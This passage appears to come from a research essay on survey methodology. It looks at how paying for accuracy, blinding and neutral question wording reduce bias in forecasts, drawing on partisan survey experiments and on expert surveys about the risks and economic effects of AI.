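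The forecasters predicted the number of deaths less accurately. Their median forecast for 2020 was about 285,000, but the official count was just under 379,000. For 2021, they gave a 5% chance of more than 300,000 deaths, and the count had reached almost 317,000 by the end of September. The two teams could agree closely while making the same large error, though there is no sign that wishful thinking caused it.

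In an anonymous survey afterwards, seven of 19 respondents said they had sometimes not reported exactly what they believed. Those seven put the average difference between their beliefs and their reports at 15%. On the forecast for 2020, that would be about 43,000 deaths, more than the forecasters expected any single policy to prevent. The estimated effect of a policy could still be right if a forecaster shifted both the baseline and the policy forecast by the same amount.

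The researchers also asked respondents about any reasons for departing from their true beliefs. Seven thought their team's median was a good guide to the other team's, even if their own was wrong. Four suspected the other team of bias, and three thought they had information that the other team lacked. So about a fifth of these respondents expected bias from a panel with a strong record, even on questions about a virus.

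Masks and lockdowns divided Americans along party lines, so this study could have shown whether people's politics affected their forecasts, but there is no record of the participants' politics or their attitudes to restrictions.

### Paying partisans for correct answers

Unemployment in the United States fell from 7.1% in 1980 to 5.5% in 1988, under Ronald Reagan, a Republican. When a national survey asked about the change, more than 80% of strong Republicans said unemployment had improved, but only about 30% of strong Democrats did. The other Democrats may have sincerely believed otherwise, or they may have known the answer and been unwilling to give Reagan credit.

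Prior, Sood and Khanna (2015), in *You Cannot be Serious*, tried to distinguish these explanations with two national surveys during the presidency of George W. Bush, another Republican. In 2004, 618 people answered five questions on topics such as the unemployment rate and the federal debt, and a randomly chosen group received $1 for each correct answer. In 2008, 1,511 people answered a similar set. One third could earn $2 per correct answer. Another third were not paid but read a message saying that the questions had right and wrong answers and that accuracy was really important to the research.

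The researchers classed a wrong answer as congenial if it made the respondent's party look good and uncongenial if it made the party look bad. Ignorance alone should produce both kinds equally often, so they measured partisan bias as the difference between the two rates. Without any incentive, 39.6% of partisans' answers were congenial errors and 28.1% were uncongenial errors, a bias of 11.5 percentage points. Payment reduced the bias to 6.1 points.

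In the 2008 survey, the unpaid appeal reduced bias about as much as payment did. Bias was 9.9 points in the control group, 3.8 with payment and 3.4 with the appeal. These estimates are imprecise, and Prior and colleagues used one-sided tests. With the more usual two-sided test, the effect of payment across both surveys would still be significant, but the effects of payment and the appeal in the 2008 survey alone would not.

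If the appeal works, organisers could use a similar one on questions where no payment is possible, including questions about extinction. The theory of scoring rules gives no reason to expect an unpaid request to change anyone's answer, but people may just have needed a reminder that the questions were factual. However, the message also promised to show respondents how many questions they had got right, which organisers could not promise for questions about extinction.

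The appeal reduced partisan bias but barely changed accuracy. Respondents who read it answered correctly 33.5% of the time, compared with 33.2% in the control group. They made fewer errors that favored their own party and more that favored the other party. A researcher who looked only at accuracy would have missed this effect. Some respondents may have overcorrected by distrusting the answer they liked and choosing one they disliked.

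Two other results suggest that party loyalty caused much of the bias. By 2008 many Republicans were unhappy with Bush's handling of the economy, which gave them less reason to make it look good. When the researchers excluded these Republicans and the few Democrats who approved of Bush, the bias in the control group was larger, and so was the effect of the incentives. Politically knowledgeable people were also the most biased when they had no incentive to be accurate. The incentives removed this pattern but had no effect on people who knew little about politics. Expertise therefore may not protect forecasters from this kind of bias, though experts may be the most able to correct it when asked.

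Bullock, Gerber and colleagues (2015), in *Partisan Bias in Factual Beliefs about Politics*, also paid people for correct answers and got broadly similar results. They attribute the bias to people giving answers they don't believe in order to show support for their party. Prior and colleagues allow that people may also be sincerely guessing based on which party is in power. A Democrat who doesn't know the unemployment rate might assume it is high because a Republican is president. Someone who wants to be accurate may notice that this is a poor way to guess.

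If people misreport on purpose, payment reveals a belief they already had, but if they guess, payment changes how they form the belief. *Partisan Bias in Surveys*, a review of this research, notes that people construct many survey answers on the spot. Few people already have in mind a probability that AI will cause a catastrophe by 2100, so most who are asked for one will also have to construct it.

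### Paying for accurate inflation forecasts

Respondents in these surveys could in principle have already known the answers. *When Talk Isn’t Cheap* (Rholes and Wabitsch, 2026) applied the same idea to forecasts of inflation over the coming year. It used one survey from September 2024, while Joe Biden, a Democrat, was president, and another from March 2025, after Donald Trump, a Republican, took office. Each survey had about 1,000 participants, and roughly half of those in the first returned for the second.

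Everyone received $2 at once and another payment a year later. The later payment was a fixed $4 for some participants, and for others it was up to $10 depending on how close their forecast came to actual inflation. The table shows all participants' forecasts in percent, with the median in brackets after the mean.

| Survey | Paid for accuracy? | Democrats | Republicans | Gap in means | Gap in medians |
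|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | No | 2.1 (2.0) | 7.3 (3.0) | 5.1 | 1.0 |
| September 2024 | Yes | 0.2 (1.9) | 2.4 (2.0) | 2.2 | 0.1 |
| March 2025 | No | 14.9 (5.0) | −1.6 (1.8) | 16.5 | 3.2 |
| March 2025 | Yes | 6.3 (4.0) | −0.6 (2.0) | 6.9 | 2.0 |

Without payment for accuracy, supporters of each party expected much higher inflation when the other party held the presidency. Payment had its largest effect on supporters of whichever party was out of power. Rholes and Wabitsch also measured how far Democrats' forecasts would have to move, on average, for their distribution to match that of Republicans' forecasts. Payment reduced this distance by 75% in the first survey and 66% in the second. They conclude that most partisan disagreement about inflation is cheap talk, meaning that people say things they don't believe because doing so has no consequences for them.

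Payment had a smaller effect on the medians. In March 2025 it narrowed the gap between the median Democrat and the median Republican from 3.2 points to 2.0, leaving more than half of it. Much of the larger effect on the averages came from people who gave extreme answers when they weren't paid for accuracy. Payment will therefore help surveys that report averages more than those that report medians, and most AI forecasting studies report medians.

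Another possible explanation is that people paid for accuracy think harder or look something up, which will change their answers most when their first guess was furthest from the truth. Rholes and Wabitsch argue that fixed differences in information cannot explain why the effect of payment moved from one party to the other after the election. But extra effort would produce the same switch if each party's first guesses were worse when it was out of power. The distinction is important for judging whether an unpaid forecaster was hiding a belief or had not yet formed one, though it hardly matters to an organiser who only wants better forecasts.

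Payment also changed how much people seemed to learn from new information. After making a forecast, each participant saw the US central bank's inflation projections and forecast again. Without payment, Democrats and Republicans appeared to differ in how much they learned from the projections. The difference disappeared when participants were paid, because Democrats changed their forecasts less. One likely reason is that people who exaggerate their first forecast have further to move. Organisers of a debate about AI could similarly mistake the withdrawal of an exaggeration for a change of mind.

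### Disagreements that payment does not remove

Other researchers have found smaller effects. The political scientist Matthew Graham reanalysed 44 experiments, covering 242 survey questions, that tried various ways to stop people from exaggerating their partisan beliefs. Exaggeration accounted for about a quarter of the measured bias, according to poliscidata's summary of his work, *Partisan 'Cheerleading' Accounts For About a Quarter of Survey Bias*. Graham and Yair, in *Less Partisan but No More Competent*, add that some studies of politically sensitive questions found no exaggeration.

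Graham also studied how Americans' opinions of the economy changed after the 2024 election, when Republicans became more positive about it and Democrats more negative. According to PsyPost, a psychology news site, Graham found that this change mostly reflected real differences in judgment. The inflation experiment, which covers the same election, suggests otherwise. The contrast may be partly due to the questions. Many people have an opinion about whether the economy is doing well, but few have a settled view on next year's inflation rate, and people who type in a number can exaggerate without an upper limit.

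False beliefs about COVID-19 could be dangerous to the people who held them. *Partisan reasoning in a high stakes environment* describes a survey from July 2020 in which some respondents lost money for wrong answers about the virus. Democrats and Republicans disagreed just as much with this penalty as without it. They also preferred different news sources, which suggests that many had sincerely reached different conclusions from what they had read.

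Peterson and Iyengar (2021), in *Partisan Gaps in Political Information and Information‐Seeking Behavior*, observed this kind of selective reading directly. They let people search for information before answering questions on subjects such as climate change and gun sales, and paid some participants for correct answers. Payment reduced the partisan gap in answers by about a third but did not change the partisan gap in the sources people chose.

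All of these experiments concern people who want their own side to look good. People who forecast AI catastrophes are more likely to fear the outcome or the consequences of underestimating the risk. In experiments by Harris and colleagues and by Liefgreen and colleagues, participants sometimes judged an event more likely when it was more severe. Adding payment to that design would directly test whether payment removes this effect. Researchers could show everyone the same probability, vary how bad the event is, and pay half the participants by a proper scoring rule. If severity raised only the unpaid answers, payment would have separated participants' beliefs from their concern about the outcome.

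### Blinding

Paying for accuracy changes what forecasters gain by reporting a probability that differs from the one they believe. Blinding removes information that would help or tempt them to do this. Organisers can hide other people's forecasts, those forecasters' names, or the reason for asking a question. They can also hide an author's name from whoever judges the work.

Hiding other people's forecasts prevents copying. In a Delphi study, experts answer the same questions over several rounds and see a summary of the group's answers only after the first round. In Karger and colleagues' pandemic study, participants worked alone for four days before they could see their team's forecasts or message board. The tournament on existential risk also began with an independent stage.

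Independent answers are valuable because their errors tend to cancel out. Suppose 12 forecasters each have a typical error of 10 percentage points. If their errors are unrelated, their average has a typical error of only 2.9 points. If any two forecasters' errors have a correlation of 0.5, the average has a typical error of 7.4 points, and adding more forecasters cannot reduce it below 7.1. Working alone prevents forecasters from copying each other, but their errors can still be correlated because they read the same articles or share the same hopes.

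After the blinding ended in the pandemic study, seven participants used their own team's median to predict the other team's. Reciprocal scoring gives forecasters a special reason to do this, because the visible median helps them predict the number that will determine their bonus. Organisers could avoid the problem by letting team members exchange arguments and evidence but hiding the numbers until the end.

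Experts in a Delphi study don't know who gave which answer, so a junior researcher can contradict a famous one, and anyone can change their mind without embarrassment. Anonymity also makes a forecast less useful for showing loyalty in public, so someone who works for an AI company or a campaign group may find it easier to give a number that colleagues would dislike.

Anonymity weakens reciprocal scoring, which relies partly on forecasters' concern for their reputation to discourage laziness. Permanent pseudonyms could preserve that concern, since forecasters can build reputations under them. Pseudonyms would work less well in a small field such as AI safety, where people may recognise one another's arguments.

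The same difficulty affects judges who score written explanations. A judge who worries about AI might give higher scores to authors known to share that worry. Removing the author's name helps only if the judge cannot infer the author's view from the text, and an explanation of why someone puts the risk of catastrophe at 20% reveals it immediately. Judges could instead score individual factual claims, with the final probability removed.

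Scientists also blind themselves to their own results. In a blind analysis, physicists may add a secret number to their data and remove it only after they have decided how to analyse them. This stops them from adjusting the method until it gives the expected answer. Forecasting researchers make many similar decisions, such as which participants to exclude and how to treat extreme answers. Prior and colleagues had to decide how close an estimate must be to count as correct. They checked their results under several definitions, including one they had fixed before collecting data. Karger and colleagues registered their exclusions and main tests in advance for the experiment on short-run questions, but not for the pandemic study.

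Researchers could apply blind analysis to forecasts about AI by replacing the forecaster group labels "worried" and "unworried" with random codes. The analysts would decide what to exclude and how to do the calculations before learning which group was which. This would protect the results from the analysts' values, but not from the forecasters'.

Hiding the purpose of a question addresses forecasters' values most directly, because people can't easily slant an answer without knowing which one helps their side. The 2008 survey by Prior and colleagues included a limited test. Half of the respondents saw questions that mentioned President Bush, and the other half saw the same questions without his name. Partisan bias was slightly higher when Bush was mentioned, and the effect of the accuracy incentives was about half as large, but neither difference was statistically significant by the usual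 standard. Leaving out the name concealed very little, because most people would still have known who was president.

The accuracy appeal in that survey appears to have had the opposite effect. It told respondents that the researchers wanted to learn whether government statistics were reaching the public, and their bias fell. The two results are compatible, because an explanation that directs attention to the facts may reduce bias, while a reminder of who benefits from the answer may increase it. Organisers who cannot hide a purpose may therefore be able to describe it in a way that favours neither side.

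Organisers could hide the purpose of some questions about AI. A forecaster might estimate next year's spending on data centres without knowing that someone will use the answer to calculate the risk of a catastrophe. Organisers could mix such questions with unrelated ones, or split a larger calculation among different people. They could not disguise the purpose of a question about whether AI will cause human extinction. Hiding a question's purpose can also reduce accuracy, because forecasters may misunderstand the question or miss relevant evidence.

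## Surveys that describe AI outcomes in neutral or evaluative words

Survey organisers can choose how to describe an outcome even when they cannot hide what the question is about. Some ask for the probability that AI's long-run effects will be "extremely bad" and leave respondents to decide what counts. Others use a mixed description, such as "human extinction or a comparably severe outcome", which combines a physical event with a value judgement. The most neutral questions are about how large AI's effects will be, or whether a measurable event, such as a given number of deaths, will happen.

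### The AI Impacts surveys

AI Impacts, a research group, has surveyed AI researchers about the future of their field since 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) covers the 2022 wave, which had 738 respondents, and the 2023 wave, which had 2,778. For the 2023 wave, the group wrote to about 20,000 people who had published at six leading venues, and 15% took part. The group ran another wave in 2024, but in October 2025 its *FAQ* still described the results as coming soon.

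Almost every respondent answered a question about how good or bad AI's long-run impact on humanity would be. Grace and colleagues told them to assume that "high-level machine intelligence", defined as unaided machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, would exist at some point. Respondents then divided 100% among five possible impacts. The best option gave fast-growing human flourishing as its example, the middle one was roughly neutral, and the worst was "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)".

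Each respondent was also randomly assigned one of three questions with a mixed description. All three began "What probability do you put on" and gave the outcome as "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". They differed only in the cause given and in whether there was a time limit. The table shows the 2023 answers. The means for the mixed questions come from an earlier version of the paper, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024).

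| Wording | Respondents | Median | Mean | Share answering 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" | 2,704 | 5% | 9.0% | 38% |
| Extinction or disempowerment from "future AI advances" | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| Extinction or disempowerment from "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| Extinction or disempowerment from "future AI advances", "within the next 100 years" | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |

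### How far wording moved the answers

Grace and colleagues assigned the three mixed questions at random, so differences between the answers must come from the wording or from chance. Respondents who read about loss of control gave a mean 3.2 percentage points higher than those who read only about AI advances. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.9 to 5.5 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The mean was 1.8 points lower with the 100-year limit, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

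The higher answers about loss of control make little sense as probabilities. Loss of control is one way AI advances could cause extinction, so extinction by that route cannot be more likely than extinction from AI advances by any route. Each respondent saw only one version of the question, so the inconsistency is between groups of respondents rather than within any one person's answers. Naming a mechanism may have made extinction easier to imagine. Some respondents may also have misread the question as asking how likely extinction would be if humans had already lost control. Values are a less obvious explanation, because both versions describe the outcome in the same words.

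A large wording effect does not by itself show that values influenced the answers, because other questions in the survey produced much larger effects without mentioning good or bad. When Grace and colleagues asked when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, the combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2047. When they asked a different random group about every occupation, the date was 2116. The response format also changed the answers. Respondents who gave a probability for each of several future years put the 50% point for high-level machine intelligence 34 years away, while those who gave a year for each of several probabilities put it 17 years away. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, lists such framing effects among the main limitations of expert surveys.

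Small probabilities may be especially unstable. Grace and colleagues cite a study in which college graduates gave estimates of extinction risk from AI nearly a million times lower when the prompt included examples of rare events, such as death by lightning, and asked for answers in the form "1 in X". AI Impacts doubts that this would happen with its own respondents, because a researcher who meant one in a million would more naturally write 0% or 1% than 5%.

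Answers can differ much more between groups of respondents than between the mixed questions. Changing the named cause in the AI Impacts survey only doubled the median. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports answers to an adapted version of the "future AI advances" question from the audience at a Harvard University event. Before the event, the median answer was in the 40–60% range and the mean was 50.5%, compared with 5% and 16.2% among AI researchers. The comparison is not exact, because the organisers added the word "unimpeded", offered ranges instead of a blank, and asked the question more than two years later. They also point out that the audience had chosen to attend.

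AI Impacts tried to limit this kind of self-selection. Its invitation described the topic as "the future of AI progress" without mentioning risk, and it paid respondents $50. Only 10.3% of respondents said they had been particularly interested in the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Among those who had given the subject little or very little thought, the median probability of extinction or disempowerment was still 5%, so committed campaigners cannot explain the overall median. Respondents who had thought more about the subject gave somewhat higher answers, either because what they learned had alarmed them or because people who were already alarmed had read more.

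### Different values or different events

In 2023, respondents on average gave "extremely bad" outcomes a probability of 9.0%, lower than the 16.2% they gave extinction or disempowerment. If evaluative words inflated estimates, the probability of "extremely bad" outcomes should have been the higher of the two. The result is surprising even if the words had no emotional effect, because "extremely bad" could include a lasting worldwide tyranny as well as extinction. The "extremely bad" question also told respondents to assume that very capable AI would exist, which should make an AI catastrophe more likely.

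The response format may explain part of the gap. When the answers must add up to 100%, someone who gives one outcome 50% has only 50% left for the other four, a limit that doesn't apply when filling in a single blank. But the format and wording were the same in 2022, when the mean for "extremely bad" was 14% and the mean for extinction or disempowerment from AI advances was 15.7%. The gap has since grown from about 2 points to 7, so neither the format nor the evaluative language can account for all of it.

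The AI Impacts questions cannot properly test the effect of evaluative words, because the event, the assumption about AI and the response format change too. They also cannot settle an objection from Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, which argues that framing questions this way promotes the idea that AI threatens humanity's existence, because every version mentions extinction. The value question uses it as the example of an extremely bad outcome.

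Even candid answers to the mixed questions can depend on values. Suppose two researchers agree on the probability of every outcome, including a 5% chance that AI kills everyone and a 10% chance that AI systems take permanent control but keep people healthy and comfortable. The first thinks losing self-government would be about as bad as extinction and answers 15%. The second would not mind it much, does not consider it "similarly severe", and answers 5%.

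AI Impacts acknowledges that it is unclear which outcomes its respondents had in mind. Some wrote comments about dangers other than extinction, and the group thinks that literal extinction may account for only a small part of the stated probabilities. Grace and colleagues suggest that most of the "extremely bad" outcomes people imagined involved extinction or severe disempowerment, because the answers to the two kinds of question were close. This is weak evidence, since people could reach similar totals by adding up different outcomes, and the medians match much better than the means.

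Values and probabilities are even harder to separate in a question about how much concern 11 scenarios deserve over the next 30 years. Of the 1,345 researchers who answered it, 86% thought that the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, and 73% thought the same of AI helping dangerous groups make powerful tools, such as engineered viruses. Grace and colleagues say they cannot tell whether respondents considered a scenario especially likely, especially disastrous or both. Someone certain of moderate harm could give the same answer as someone who sees a small chance of mass death.

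### Asking about magnitude instead

Since mid-2025 the Forecasting Research Institute has run a regular survey, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). The panel includes AI scientists, people in industry, policy researchers and economists, along with about 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the American public. In the eighth wave, from April 20 to May 11, 2026, the institute asked separately how large AI's effects would be and whether they would be good.

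The panel forecast the size of AI's impact on society using the Technological Richter Scale, which the forecaster Nate Silver devised to rank technologies. Credit cards are at Level 7, "technology of the decade", and electricity is at Level 8, "technology of the century". Agriculture is at Level 9, and the rise of humans is at Level 10. Panelists gave the probability that AI would reach each level by 2040. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), experts gave an average of 35% to Level 8, 24% to Level 9 and 11% to Level 10. Superforecasters gave 34%, 23% and 8.5%. AI could reach Level 10 by curing every disease or by wiping out humanity, so a forecaster can give it a high probability out of either hope or fear.

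When the institute asked about AI's overall impact on the United States over the next 20 years, 57.5% of experts, 69.8% of superforecasters and 42.0% of the public expected it to be somewhat or very positive. These figures are shares of people, whereas the 35% for Level 8 is an average probability, so they cannot be compared directly. But the questions clearly measure different things, because experts and superforecasters nearly agreed about the size of AI's impact, while the share expecting a positive one was 12 points higher among superforecasters.

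This difference may come from the panelists' forecasts rather than their values. In the same wave, 68.4% of experts but only 50.9% of superforecasters expected AI to make people worse at forming meaningful relationships. Someone who expects that has a factual reason to rate the overall impact lower. To rate how positive the impact will be, a panelist has to forecast effects on health, work, relationships and much else, then decide how much each one matters. Two panelists can disagree at either step, and a single rating does not show at which step they disagree.

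### Asking about measurable events

The ninth wave, conducted in May and June 2026, included questions about measurable events. In one, panelists gave the probability that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports the medians, shown here beside results from the eighth wave.

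| Group | Mean expected level of impact by 2040 | Share expecting a positive impact on the US | Median probability of a major harm event by 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 8.06 | 57.5% | 62% |
| Superforecasters | 7.89 | 69.8% | 70% |
| Public | 7.25 | 42.0% | 35% |

The group most optimistic about AI's overall impact also thought a major harm event most likely, and the least optimistic group thought it least likely. If people's answers had depended on whether they liked AI, the order should have been reversed. This is some of the better evidence that people can forecast a harmful event without simply expressing how they feel about AI.

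This evidence is still limited because it compares three groups rather than individual panelists. Within each group, the people who disliked AI most might have given the highest probabilities of harm. The public also expected AI to have a smaller impact than the other groups did, which could explain why fewer of them expected either great benefits or major accidents. Also, AI's overall impact could be very positive even if an event kills 50 people.

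The institute defined a larger catastrophe as more than a tenth of the world's population dying within five years. Panelists could not disagree about whether such an event was bad enough to count. But the definition excludes the earlier example, in which people live comfortably but lose self-government. If panelists gave a lower probability than respondents to the AI Impacts survey, the reason might therefore be that the question covered fewer outcomes, and the difference would not show that neutral wording had removed an exaggeration.

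Even when a question specifies a death toll, people can disagree about what caused the deaths. The institute asked about catastrophes directly caused by AI and, separately, about catastrophes from any cause. In their written explanations, some panelists said AI was becoming so involved in every kind of danger that they could hardly imagine a catastrophe without it. Others thought the dangers unrelated to AI were substantial. This disagreement is more about causation than values, but it could change an answer just as much.

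Precise criteria can also exclude events that seem relevant. In the ninth wave, forecasters predicted when the US, the UK or the European Union would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds. On June 12, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. This did not count because the models had already been released, so a forecaster who had foreseen tougher government action could have received no credit for it.

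Anyone can check the answers to such narrow questions. In late 2025 the median expert on the panel predicted that the best AI system would score 14% on a set of hard programming problems in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. The experts' values may have had nothing to do with this error, but the institute could at least detect it. Nobody can score a forecast of an "extremely bad" outcome this way unless people first agree on what the words mean.

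Neutral questions can still cause confusion when researchers report the answers. In an early wave, the institute described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress, then asked what percentage of LEAP panelists would choose each as the best description of the world at the end of 2030. *Introducing LEAP* presented the average answer for rapid progress as a 23% chance that it would happen. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) pointed out that the question asked about the panel's choices, not the probability of each scenario. A forecaster who is certain that progress will be moderate might still expect 23% of the panel to call it rapid.

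### Rating likelihood and desirability separately

Researchers can also ask each person how likely an outcome is and how good it would be, then check whether the answers are related. Brauner, Glawe and colleagues did this in *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2024), surveying 119 academic AI experts, mostly in Germany, and 1,100 members of the German public. They wrote 71 short statements about AI, such as "AI creates many jobs" and "AI considers humans as a threat". Each participant rated 15 of them, chosen at random, on six-point scales.

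Participants rated whether each development would happen within ten years, from "will not happen" to "will happen". They also rated its value from negative to positive, "assuming this development comes true". This assumption lets people say that a development would be terrible without first deciding whether they think it will happen. Participants also rated how risky each development would be for them personally and how useful it would be.

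Brauner and colleagues averaged each participant's ratings and compared the averages across people. Among experts, likelihood and value correlated at 0.39, so those who rated the developments as more likely also tended to view them more favourably. Among the public, the correlation was only 0.04 and not statistically significant. *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2024), a companion analysis of the public's answers, compared the 71 statements instead of the people. Perceived risk and benefit together explained 96.4% of the variation in value, and likelihood again had no significant relationship with it.

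The public's results do not prove that people's beliefs were independent of their values. If hopeful people overestimated the likelihood of developments they wanted and fearful people overestimated the likelihood of those they dreaded, the two tendencies could cancel out. There is a hint of this in the public's data, where expected likelihood rose slightly with both perceived benefit (a correlation of 0.14) and perceived risk (0.21), which have opposite effects on value.

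The correlation between the experts' ratings does not prove that they were biased. A single factual belief can affect both ratings. An expert who thinks AI will diagnose illness more accurately than doctors has good reason both to expect hospitals to adopt it and to welcome it. People also work to bring about developments they want and to prevent those they fear, so desirable developments may be more likely. People may also come to approve of whatever they regard as inevitable. Some of the correlation might even come from the random choice of statements, since an expert who happened to receive many that were both plausible and pleasant would have high averages on both scales.

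The same difficulty affects attempts to correct forecasts for desirability. *Desirability bias in foresight* (Ecken, Gnatzy and von der Gracht, 2011) analysed six Delphi studies and found that participants systematically gave higher probabilities to developments they wanted and lower ones to developments they did not. Ecken and colleagues warn that this could lead to poor decisions when a whole panel wants the same thing, and they propose a way to measure the bias after a study is finished. *Biases in future-oriented Delphi studies* considers how organisers might design studies to reduce it.

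Correcting forecasts for experts' values can erase real disagreement about the technology. Suppose one expert thinks a medical AI will be very accurate, gives it an 80% chance of widespread adoption and rates its value at +60 on a scale from −100 to +100. A second expert thinks it will make dangerous mistakes, gives adoption a 30% chance and rates its value at −40. On a straight line through these answers, each extra point of value goes with an extra half point of probability. If an analyst uses that line to adjust both experts to a neutral value of zero, both forecasts become 50%. This removes a bias if wishful thinking caused the difference, but if the experts' beliefs about accuracy caused it, the adjustment hides a disagreement that a hospital would want to know about.

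A correction based on differences between panelists also requires their ratings to differ. If every expert rates a development at +60, the analyst cannot tell from their answers how much lower an indifferent person's forecast would be.

Experiments avoid some of these problems by changing how bad an outcome is while holding the evidence fixed, as the studies of weather warnings did. Researchers cannot easily do that for AI because they have no agreed probability to show participants, but they can ask everyone to assume the same facts. In the medical example, they could ask both experts to forecast adoption assuming that the system makes half as many mistakes as doctors. If the expert who likes the system still gives a much higher probability, beliefs about its accuracy cannot be the reason.

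## A survey that asks separately about AI progress, its effects and policy preferences

When forecasters all assume the same facts, researchers can see whether they disagree about those facts or about what would follow from them. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) used this approach to separate three questions that people often confuse: how fast AI would progress, what a given amount of progress would do to the American economy, and, the only one about preferences, which policies the government should adopt.

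### Participants and incentives

The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026. The final sample had 69 economists, 52 AI experts (27 from industry and 25 policy researchers), 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the American public. About 3% of the 4,866 invited experts completed the survey. The economists who responded were younger and more often European than those invited, so the researchers gave extra weight to experienced and North American participants. The weighting left some of the main forecasts unchanged and lowered others. The weights depended only on experience and location, so they could not correct for any tendency of people with strong views about AI to accept the invitation more often.

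The questions took participants eight hours on average. Experts received $100 an hour, superforecasters $60 an hour, and members of the public $30 or $40 in total. The researchers also promised prizes of $500 or $100 for the best written explanations of forecasts, but no payment depended on how accurate the forecasts were.

A prize for a good explanation may encourage careful thought, but it doesn't penalise exaggeration, because a skilled writer can defend an exaggerated number well. In the inflation experiment by Rholes and Wabitsch, paying for accuracy greatly reduced partisan differences, but we can't tell whether it would have changed these forecasts. Accuracy prizes would have been practical for at least some questions, since official statistics will show how accurate the forecasts for 2030 were.

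### Three scenarios for 2030

Karger and colleagues wrote long descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030. In the slow scenario, AI can do about half of the freelance software jobs that would take an experienced person a day. It can write respectable short stories, and robots can load a dishwasher in some modern homes with occasional human help. In the moderate scenario, AI can do almost all software jobs of up to five days, and robots can do the dishes in any American home as fast as most people. In the rapid scenario, no freelance software engineer can outperform AI, a single AI agent can write a novel worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, and household robots can also fix the plumbing.

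A capability counted only if AI could do the task about as cheaply and reliably as a human professional. The scenarios describe what AI can do, whether or not anyone uses it. An economist could therefore expect AI to match every bookkeeper by 2030 and still expect most firms to employ bookkeepers.

Participants imagined a panel of experts choosing the scenario that best matched the world at the end of 2030. They gave the probability that each scenario would be the panel's most common choice. This wording avoids the confusion over the early LEAP question, which asked what percentage of panelists would choose each scenario. However, the researchers showed participants the average expert answers to that earlier question, which may have drawn participants' probabilities closer together.

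Participants then forecast economic outcomes four times, once for each scenario and once unconditionally, based on everything they believed about AI and the rest of the world. The outcomes were neutral statistics. One was annual growth, after inflation, in gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything the country produces. Another was the labour force participation rate (62.6% at the start of 2025), the share of people aged 16 and over who have a job or are looking for one. The table shows the economists' average probabilities and median forecasts.

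| Scenario | Probability | Annual GDP growth, 2025–2029 | Annual GDP growth, 2045–2049 | Labour force participation, start of 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 38.6% | 2.0% | 2.0% | 61.5% |
| Moderate | 47.4% | 2.6% | 2.8% | 60.7% |
| Rapid | 14.0% | 3.3% | 3.5% | 59.3% |
| Unconditional | – | 2.5% | 2.5% | 61.0% |

Even in the rapid scenario, the median economist expected growth below the roughly 4.1% that the United States averaged between 1951 and 1973. The other groups' median forecasts for 2045–2049 in this scenario were higher than the economists', at 4.0% for superforecasters, 4.5% for the public and 5.3% for AI experts. In their rationales, economists often pointed out that electricity and personal computers took decades to raise productivity.

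A growth forecast can also include a forecast of catastrophe. The instructions told participants to enter −100% if they thought human economic activity would cease. For selected questions, participants gave their 10th and 90th percentile forecasts of growth. One superforecaster entered −100% as the 10th percentile for 2050 and explained that humanity had a 40% chance of going extinct if anyone developed artificial general intelligence. An economist entered −100% as the 10th percentile and 20%, representing a material utopia, as the 90th. Neither had to decide whether an outcome was "extremely bad". But these answers hardly affect the published medians, since a median does not depend on how far the most extreme answers are from the rest.

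### Checking that the answers fit together

A person's unconditional forecast should be close to the average of their scenario forecasts, weighted by the probability they give each scenario. The economists' figures for 2025–2029 pass this test as a group:

0.386 × 2.0% + 0.474 × 2.6% + 0.140 × 3.3% ≈ 2.5%

Karger and colleagues ran several such coherence checks on each person's answers. They flagged anyone whose unconditional forecast fell outside the range of their three scenario forecasts, such as someone who predicted growth of 2%, 3% and 4% in the scenarios but 5% overall. They also flagged answers outside broad limits, and answers in which faster AI progress had the opposite effect from the one that more than 85% of participants expected.

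The researchers then invited the experts and superforecasters to review their flagged answers, and told them they need not change answers that reflected their true beliefs. If an unconditional forecast remained outside the range, the researchers dropped that person's answers on that outcome. The whole process changed the results only slightly. For example, the economists' median growth forecast for 2025–2029 in the rapid scenario fell from 3.5% to 3.3%.

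These checks could catch a forecaster who exaggerated only the headline number, but not one who exaggerated every number by a similar amount. Some of the flags may also have encouraged conformity, because an economist with an unusual but sincere theory might have abandoned it after learning that it looked like a mistake.

### Disagreement about AI or about its effects

Economists and AI researchers have predicted that AI will add anywhere from 0.1% to 30% to annual growth over the next decade, according to AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026). Cunningham (2025) compared a number of these forecasts in *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth*. Karger and colleagues quote Cunningham's explanation for the differences: "The disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics." If this is right, a sceptic and an enthusiast who agreed about what AI could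 do would make similar growth forecasts.

Karger and colleagues tested the idea by decomposing the variance of the forecasts. Variance measures the spread of possible outcomes as their average squared distance from the mean. The researchers pooled the full range of outcomes that each economist considered possible, then calculated how much of the total variance came from each of four sources.

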